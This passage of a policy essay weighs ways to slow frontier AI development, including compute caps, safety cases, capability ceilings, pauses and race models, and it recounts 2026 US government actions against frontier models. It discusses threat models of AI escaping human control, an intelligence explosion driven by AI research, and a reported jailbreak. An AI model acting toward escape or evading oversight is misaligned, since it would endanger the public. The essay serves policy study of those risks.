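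Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid classifying safety research. The law would require companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers, perhaps 70%, and another for safety research, perhaps 25%, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. They would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because competitors could read the results.

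Leicht still considers limits on inputs "fairly easy to game". *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as companies approach that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the first. Because the first cap would cover all research compute, companies would not get around it by moving chips from training runs to experiments.

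Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when models are improving quickly. They would use both if politics were no obstacle, but they think the two are close enough in value that advocates should support whichever is more likely to become law.

The compute that a cap frees could matter as much as the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that needs more compute for safety research and can take it either from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level of capability. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe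 from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did no more than one percentage point better.

This suggests that much of the benefit of a cap might be available without any delay. But every capability in Gan's model has a preset deadline, so a long slowdown could not have come out as the best option. The result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has good data on that.

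### Blocking models that lack a safety case

A safety case is a detailed argument that a system will not cause serious harm or escape human control. In the version Westover criticises, outside auditors judge the argument, and a company that fails to convince them must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. The delay is unpredictable and could range from nothing to years, depending on how soon the company convinces the auditors.

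The rule is attractive because it slows only development that nobody can show to be safe, whereas caps and waiting periods also slow harmless progress. Carlsmith compares it to the regulation of nuclear power and commercial flight. He argues that if a failure could kill everyone, a company should have to make at least as detailed a case for safety as those industries do and have a neutral third party approve it. Lifland reports that Amodei finds this general kind of blocking more promising than compute caps. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has likewise argued for restricting the internal use of models over reallocating compute.

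Westover's first objection would apply even if auditors could correctly identify every dangerous deployment. A company close to building a dangerous model might have poor security, and a foreign state could then steal its methods and build the model itself. The rule might also act too late. Even a driver who knows exactly where a cliff is should brake early, in case the brakes work less well than expected. And if releasing a model or testing it on hacking tasks might lead to a halt, companies would have a reason to do less of both, and the public would know less about what the models can do.

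Theft is also a risk with waiting periods, because a finished model that a company may not use for 60 days is no harder to steal than one in daily use. A compute cap protects better against theft because it delays the creation of both the model and the methods behind it.

Westover also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would let companies go on as before, but with official approval. Auditors might also treat some companies more leniently than others. But Westover acknowledges that the halts could instead last too long and allow a hostile country to build powerful AI first.

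The state of the science supports Westover's doubts about the quality of safety cases, but it doesn't show what auditors would do with weak ones. Aviation and nuclear regulators often refuse permission when the evidence is poor, and a law could require AI auditors to do the same. The rule would then be close to a pause, and companies would have a strong incentive to pay for better assessment methods.

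The two sides disagree more about what to do first than about the eventual system. Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be the best regulation if governments could run it competently. For example, a company might have to keep the existential risk from its work below 1% a month. Unlike a cap or a wait, such a limit would reward a company for switching to safer algorithms, even if they were ten times less efficient. Westover wants caps or long waits now, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Leicht also recommends a sequence that combines input limits, safety gates and limits on speed.

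### A ceiling on capability

A stricter rule would forbid AI systems above a chosen level of ability. At The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, several speakers in October 2026 thought such a limit might be necessary, but they gave few details (Newton 2026, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*). Depending on the level, the limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

A ceiling on training would prevent an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasted, if everyone obeyed it. If the ceiling applied only to product releases, companies could continue the explosion internally. A narrower version, which Lifland and Dean call a freeze, would let companies build more capable models but not use them for AI research. Westover suggests a freeze that would bar all models made after January 2026 from that research. Unlike a waiting period, a freeze would never let companies use newer models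 for AI research, so the gap between the newest models and the ones used for research would keep growing.

A ceiling on each system's ability would not limit how much work many systems could do together, so millions of copies of a permitted model might still make rapid progress. Newton therefore mentions limits on the number of copies and on their compute as other possible forms of the rule.

Regulators would also need a way to measure ability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index of many tests, some of them hidden from the companies, because a company that knew all the tests could prepare its models for them. The ceiling would become harder to enforce each year, since better software would keep reducing the compute needed to exceed it. Newton adds that the means to enforce it do not yet exist.

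If regulators raised the ceiling on a schedule, it would become a speed limit. Leicht favours preparing for this partly because a government could enforce it without first deciding whether a runaway process was possible. A company that tried to start one would break the limit whatever method it used. Leicht also thinks the industry might benefit, because politicians may impose much harsher controls, possibly close to nationalisation, if AI develops faster than institutions can cope with. But enforcing the limit depends on tests that detect progress soon enough to stop it, whereas an auditor can count chips before a model exists.

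### A full pause

A pause is the simplest rule to describe. Lifland and colleagues say that the US government could impose one on American companies with almost no preparation, for instance by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers. They see it as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready. In December 2026 Lifland went further and called for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

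Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable". But Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

A two-year pause delays an intelligence explosion by two years only if nobody makes progress in the meantime. Governments can monitor large data centres, but algorithmic research needs much less visible equipment. Carlsmith calculates how soon a developer that ignored the pause could catch up, using an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

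The growth model uses a more recent figure, a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, which would shorten these times to about 15 months and two and a half years. But Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on it and they would have less compute for experiments. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably maintain a pause for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

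Carlsmith also offers a way to judge whether another year of delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations are given. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily meet this standard, because researchers would make the easiest safety improvements first. The calculation leaves out the practical harms of enforcing a pause, including a dangerous concentration of power.

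Choosing when to pause is also difficult. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when the most dangerous period will begin. A pause that comes too early stops development when safety work achieves less, and prevents people from learning when the dangerous period will come. The essay favors brakes that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. Carlsmith prefers a system that applies restraint at each new level of capability and includes a way to approve the next step. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that solves the problem.

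### Whether progress would catch up after a slowdown

Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. This might happen, for example, through an "overhang", a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up while a rule is in force. If the rule ended suddenly, companies could use it all at once, and AI capabilities might jump. Carlsmith worries that such a jump would harm a society that had not adapted to the accumulated progress.

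Suppose a law halted frontier training for two years while companies tripled their stock of chips each year. When the law expired, a company could begin a training run nine times as large as its last one. Without the law, it might have trained a model of intermediate size after one year, and people could have studied that model before the larger run. The pause would not change when the larger run began, but it would remove this intermediate step.

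AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for this outcome. Somebody must suddenly lift or evade the restriction, and progress must then be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been. The second condition is doubtful for an intelligence explosion. In the example, the intermediate model would have spent a year helping to improve its successor. Stockpiled chips cannot replace that research, although human researchers might have found some of the same improvements during the pause. The more progress depends on AI systems building their successors, the less of it companies can recover quickly after a halt.

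A large stock of chips could still make the explosion faster once it began. In the growth model, if doubling the workforce doubles the rate of discovery, tripling the compute for automated researchers makes progress about three times as fast at the start. A pause that ended just before full automation might therefore delay the explosion but leave people less time to respond once it started. For the same reason, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that an early pause may not lengthen the most dangerous period, and may even shorten it.

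The size of the overhang depends on the rule. A waiting period usually holds back one new model at a time and releases it on a known date. A research compute cap leaves the chips serving customers, so society at least gets used to existing models, but companies could return those chips to research as soon as the cap ended. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that went from 15% back to 64% would immediately more than quadruple its research compute.

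Governments could reduce the danger by limiting chip production as well as chip use, or by raising a cap in small steps and stopping if capabilities rose faster than expected. Letting the whole restriction expire on a fixed date would be riskier, because companies would know when to have their chips ready.

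## Whether competition makes a slowdown impossible

A research compute cap or a waiting period delays an intelligence explosion only if nobody outside its reach causes one first. Vinge argued in 1993 that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress towards the singularity would continue, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that safety rules built into the machines, if strict enough to work, would make them less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs.

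The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a longer version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that powerful technologies arrive through hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, and that regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the exponential trends in computing and biotechnology, which continued while extensive rules were in force. When the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem-cell research, for example, scientists moved faster on other methods, such as turning skin cells directly into other kinds of cell. Kurzweil thought that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress, and that even this would probably not remove the danger, because work would continue underground and tend towards the more destructive uses.

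There is a serious argument that competition makes any slowdown impossible. Whoever first builds far more capable AI gains an advantage over everyone who holds back, and every company and government knows that the others know this. A company or government that would prefer a world without the technology may therefore still build it, because holding back would change only who wins. An agreement to slow down would help only if someone could enforce it everywhere, which might require more surveillance than a free society would accept. On this view, a law in one country would change where the singularity happens but not when.

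### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, instead recommended "relinquishment" in an essay for Wired (2000), which meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge to limit the technologies that depend on them. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that the harm from one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. Joy considered building defences against each technology, but thought the defences would be at least as dangerous as the threats, and he saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

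His model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so American research would have created new threats to Americans. The US government concluded that it was safer not to go first, whereas Vinge assumed that being first is always better.

Joy did not think relinquishment would be easy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler might get one, and they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy suspected that the project had built up too much momentum to stop. He also expected commercial technologies to be harder to give up than military ones, because companies profit from them and have secrets to protect from inspectors.

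Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that abandoning whole fields of technology would be "economic suicide" and would leave deadly expertise to less responsible people, such as terrorists. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad a restriction should be. A rule against using the newest models for AI research is closer to Kurzweil's guideline than to a ban on computing, so he may not have thought such a rule futile in principle.

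### How well the premises hold up

Kurzweil's own examples undercut the claim that regulation has no effect. In *The Singularity Is Near* he complains that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration delays new health technologies by five to ten years. He also blames activists for delaying Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. These examples are consistent with his view if rules delay particular technologies while money and talent move to others and the overall trend continues. But AI is a particular technology, and five years is much longer than the estimated delay from any of the waiting periods or compute caps described earlier.

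Some technology enthusiasts also doubted that progress simply moves to wherever the rules are weakest. A libertarian blogger at Fight Aging! objected in 2005 that the world has no fixed amount of incentive or freedom to do research. If bad rules reduce both in one country, the lost work may not reappear in another.

People who argue that the singularity is inevitable also tend to treat a delay as worthless unless it is permanent. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI risk often make this mistake and treat any economic pressure as infinitely strong. Vinge's argument and Chalmers's doubt about indefinite prevention are much weaker objections to a delay of two years.

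Whether somebody else can always take over depends on the technology. Kurzweil was thinking partly of engineered pathogens, which he expected an ordinary college laboratory could make. Frontier AI currently needs far more equipment. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and that large amounts of compute are expensive and easy to track. By the estimates given earlier, an underground project with a hundredth of the leader's compute might need years to catch up. Better software will make hidden projects more practical over time, although AI Impacts and Carlsmith both expect software to improve more slowly during a long pause.

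The remaining claim is that everyone able to race would choose to, however dangerous they think racing is. Whether this is true depends on what the competitors want and what they know about each other.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

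A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning when both plan to take full precautions. A team that lowered its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an average loss of half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

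If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team still wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little hope of winning otherwise, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is one in three.

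The same pair becomes much more dangerous if both teams know both capabilities, because the weaker team can see that it is only 0.3 behind. If the stronger team kept its safety at 0.75, the weaker one could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.45, and it would prefer a 45% chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, which raises the risk of disaster to 70%. Knowledge can also lower the risk, since a team that sees it is more than 1 ahead takes full precautions. But that happens only a quarter of the time, and the average risk is five in twelve, or about 42%.

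The formulas in the model give the following risks of disaster for this case and some variations on it.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

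Halving the enmity reduces the risk by nearly half when the teams have some information. Raising µ also helps, because the outcome then depends more on ability and less on cutting corners. Going from two teams to five greatly increases the risk in this example, even if the teams have no information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

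In the model, the harmful information is about capability, and no team can observe a rival's precautions and respond to them. An agreement to slow down would depend on that kind of observation, so the model does not imply that governments should keep secrets from each other. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Public league tables of AI performance are closer to the kind of information that is harmful in the model.

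The model also leaves out agreements and has each team make only one decision, so it cannot show that a slowdown is impossible. It shows that competition can push teams into taking risks none of them would take alone, and that this pressure varies greatly in strength. Real teams may disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A team that underestimates the danger would skip precautions even where the model predicts that teams would take all of them.

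In a 2023 Time article, Grace questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing. She also listed factors that a simple race model tends to leave out, including how much a slower pace improves safety and how bad it is to come second.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much these matter. Suppose two countries would each have an even chance of winning a race, and the winner would avoid disaster 60% of the time. If one country held back, the other would certainly win, but without the pressure it would avoid disaster 90% of the time. With the same values as before, racing is worth 0.6 − 0.3e to the first country, and holding back is worth 0.9 − 0.9e. Holding back is therefore better whenever e is below 0.5, as it would be for a country that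 merely dislikes the prospect of its rival's success. A country that regards that success as nearly as bad as extinction will race.

The people who make the decision may care more than the public about who wins. Grace observes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to researchers and investors who hope for fame or money. In the model's terms, their enmity could be much higher than everyone else's.

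### Changing the prize

Governments can influence the race by changing what the winner receives. Economists often model research races as contests in which every team pays to compete but only the winner receives a prize. In a simple version, a team's chance of success is a × x/(b + x + y), where x is its own investment and y is its rivals'. Here a is the highest chance of success its technology allows, and b measures the difficulty of the problem. If a team invests as much as it can without expecting a loss, and each unit of investment costs a fraction p of the prize, it will invest a/p − b. The team with the highest a/p − b invests so much that the others would expect to lose money, so they stay out.

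For a leading team with a = 0.5, p = 0.1 and b = 1, the investment is 4 units and the chance of success is 40%. A 50% tax on the prize would cut the investment to 1.5 units and the chance of success to 30%, and an 80% tax would end the project. The rate could also depend on safety, from a low rate for a safe system up to 100% for the most dangerous kind, so that a team could no longer profit from skimping on safety.

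Governments could also attach safety conditions to what they buy, or offer a second prize for less powerful systems. The second prize could backfire by increasing investment in research. If the team in the example also had up to a 50% chance of a consolation prize worth a fifth of the full one, it would invest 5 units instead of 4. The tax has a more basic weakness: a country that taxed only its own companies would improve the odds for foreign ones. A company that had won the race in the strongest sense might also be impossible to tax.

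### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people could have developed but did not, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. If these examples hold, competition does not always defeat restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

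Nuclear power is the most fully documented case. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American protesters blocked individual plants from the early 1960s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later tightened its safety rules repeatedly, sometimes while plants were being built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies began no reactors between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished. AI Impacts estimates that the United States gave up tens of billions of dollars a year as a result, and that thousands or tens of thousands more people died each year, mostly from coal and gas plant pollution. Italy closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011.

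This restraint lasted for decades without a world government, but other countries did not join in. France produces about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are building many reactors. The countries that held back could tolerate this because they had other sources of electricity and because French reactors did not make Italy less secure. Much of the benefit they gave up was cleaner air, which no company can sell. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute for it and might have reason to fear countries that kept developing it.

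Recent events in the United States suggest that restraint weakens when a strategic motive appears. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names technology companies, which want power for data centres, among the main backers of a nuclear revival. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that changing nuclear regulation for the sake of AI may increase tolerance of radiation risk. The institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* adds that the government justifies the extra risk partly by the technological edge AI would give over adversaries. So the race for AI is already helping to loosen an old restraint on another technology, which supports Vinge more than the earlier history does.

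Biological weapons are a closer military parallel. After the United States gave them up, governments agreed to ban them in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and no country now openly has a programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued to develop the weapons, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The incentive to cheat resembled the one for AI, since the two sides were enemies and laboratories are easy to hide, but cheating was probably much less valuable. Grace wonders whether such weapons are useful at all, and the Soviet programme did not give the Soviet Union control of the world. Other countries could survive one violation of the ban, but a single hidden intelligence explosion might make an AI agreement worthless.

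Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, offers much larger gains. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Many governments could afford that alone, but none has done it. For a long time, climate scientists and activists discouraged even research. That taboo broke when the editor of a major climate journal challenged it, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Disapproval within a small scientific community can apparently hold back a young field, though one respected member can end that restraint. AI research, by contrast, is already a vast industry. The incentives also differ, because a cooler planet benefits everyone and gives no country power over another.

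Covid vaccine makers obeyed rules that slowed them down, even though they were competing for an enormous market. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But ethics boards have kept these trials rare for decades, and nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Breaking the rules could have damaged the companies' standing with doctors and regulators, and they would have gained little, since demand for the vaccines would not disappear soon.

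These cases refute the claim that people cannot resist a valuable technology. They are much weaker evidence of how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts looked for successes, and it agrees that most technologies never face a ban. It also names the biggest reason for doubt, which is that nobody in these cases clearly stood to collect the gains. AI companies, by contrast, expect large gains. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that an AI system can be trained within a year and may pay for itself a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power.

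Another difference is how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that stops most of them removes most of the risk. A single AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough to prevent the danger, though it could still delay it. AI Impacts notes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, while the proposals for pacing AI mostly aim to gain a year or two.

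In one respect, AI should be easier to resist than nuclear power or challenge trials. People gave those up mainly to protect others, whereas an uncontrolled AI would also harm whoever built it. Grace argues that developers would have no reason to build such a system if they expected it to harm them. However, many developers don't expect this.

### What happens to followers when the leader slows down

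The countries that kept building nuclear plants after America stopped did not develop better ones. AI Impacts reports that they still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor is based on one that an American laboratory ran from 1965 to 1969, and its newer pebble-bed reactor is based on a German demonstration plant that opened in 1967. AI Impacts concludes that American rules slowed nuclear research around the world. But those countries may also have kept the old designs because they were good enough.

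A similar effect is possible in AI because followers learn from the leader. They can read its research, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal one of its models. Each of these is easier than making the same advances alone, so a leader that slows down gives its followers less to copy. AI Impacts argues that, in general, preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. It also argues that centres of innovation are hard to build, so if regulation destroys one, the work does not usually reappear in another country.

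The opposing argument is that a slowdown would let followers take the lead. In the blogger Scott Alexander's version, which Grace reports, campaigns for caution would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful developers would build the dangerous systems first and their values would shape the future.

Both arguments can be right at once, as another invented example shows. Suppose the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress each year. A follower working alone would make only 6, but copying the leader adds one month of progress a year for each month the follower is behind. The follower therefore settles six months behind and keeps pace. If the leader slows to 8 months of progress a year, the follower eventually slows to 8 as well, and the gap shrinks to two months. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after about eight months and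 takes the lead. It then has nobody to copy, so it advances at 6 months a year, half the leader's original pace.

In this example, the leader stays in front as long as it goes faster than the follower could go alone. It loses part of its lead if it slows moderately and all of it if it pauses completely, but the frontier slows in both cases. The most important number is therefore how fast the follower could go alone. Outsiders cannot easily measure this while the follower is still copying the leader, and both sides of the argument have a motive to choose estimates that support their case.

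History offers some support for each side. AI Impacts reports that only two of the roughly ten nuclear powers, the United States and France, developed the bomb independently, which suggests that most followers depend heavily on leaders. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Under looser rules, Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

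A much older case went badly for the country in the lead. In the early 1400s, Ming China stopped sending out its treasure fleets. AI Impacts thinks the decision delayed colonialism by about 50 years worldwide and may have affected China's development for centuries. Other countries eventually took the sea routes and the power that came with them. AI Impacts is unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology, so the comparison is weak evidence.

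A smaller lead can also make the final stage more dangerous. In the version of the race model where all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. Between bitter rivals, a slowdown that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. A leader that plans to use its lead to be more cautious at the end therefore has a reason not to lose it earlier. This is one of the better arguments for a moderate slowdown over a unilateral pause, and for slowing all the leading developers together where possible.

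The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether one company or a whole country slows down. If several companies are almost level, one can stop without slowing progress at the frontier much, because the others can advance without its help. A national rule that binds all of them also slows the nearest competitors, so the length of the delay depends on foreign followers, which may be further behind and more dependent on copying the leaders.

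Once AI can do AI research, followers may not depend on the leader for long. A country that copies or steals a system capable of replacing its researchers can use it to improve its own models, and no longer needs the leader's next model. In the invented example, the country's independent speed would jump from 6 months of progress a year to a much higher rate, perhaps above the leader's restricted pace. A leader's slowdown therefore holds back its followers most if it begins before such a system exists. After that, the delay depends much more on whether the leader can keep the system from being stolen.

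## Who could impose a slowdown, and how compliance would be checked

The United States government is best placed to slow frontier AI because the leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) fall under American law. Congress has not yet passed a law for this purpose, but in the summer of 2026 the government forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back a model.

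### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

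OpenAI yielded to the government without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The government had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

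The legal basis for such a system is weak. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a court can strike down a requirement only if someone challenges it, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may prefer to cooperate.

These events show that the government can control the release of a model within days. They show much less about its power over research inside a company, where an intelligence explosion would begin. The June order did cover "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the wording quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a long ban of this kind could disrupt their work. But American employees could still use the models,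 and the order did not forbid anyone to run experiments or train a successor.

A ban on release could speed up research for a while. If a company cannot sell access to its newest model, it can use the chips that would have served customers to run automated researchers. In the growth model, that would raise k, the constant that links software quality to the amount of research labour. The ban would slow research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for more chips and by giving competitors less to copy.

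The restriction on Anthropic lasted 19 days. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* attributes this partly to comparable models remaining available elsewhere. Such competition is a bigger problem for a ban aimed at one company than for a rule that binds every American developer.

### How a government could abuse the power to stop a model

The June order also shows the danger of leaving such decisions to officials' discretion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the government acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were protecting the public or punishing the company.

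The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how the government could abuse its review of frontier models. A president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one his family had invested in. Or an administration could name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" and give it early access to a powerful model before an election, while refusing the other party. Either could happen in secret, because the government has not published its review framework. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

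The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction, let companies challenge restrictions in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the president. These safeguards would take time to use. The delay matters little if an official wrongly blocks a product for a month, but it could matter a great deal if a court wrongly suspends a halt during an intelligence explosion. A law could address this by letting an emergency order take effect immediately and expire unless a court or Congress confirms it.

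An official who must decide whether a model is "unacceptably dangerous" has more room for favouritism than one who must check whether a company has exceeded a fixed amount of compute. But even a numerical limit can favour larger companies. If every company may use 15% of its compute for capability research, a company with four times as many chips as its competitor may do four times as much of that research.

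Companies may also try to write the rules themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and wrote that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed the legal waiting period described earlier, which would be a real constraint on the company. Lawmakers therefore have reason to judge a company's proposed text separately from its public statements about risk.

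### The White House Accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

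None of these commitments limits the speed of AI development. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had warned the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory standards and independent evaluations, including of models that companies use only internally. The accord could still lead to regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, and the government has since set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire outside auditors. Auditors who already know a company's systems could later check its compliance with a binding limit.

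*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could impose stricter rules than Congress.

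| Measure | Is it binding? | Who would evaluate models? | Could it limit the pace of research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | The companies and auditors they hire | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, with approval required before release | Independent organisations | Not directly |
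| SAFE AI Act | Yes, with safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

MONITOR would give a legal basis to what the administration already does informally. Like the June order, it would mainly control the release of models. A company could still build a model, use it to improve the next one and seek approval only when it wanted to sell a product.

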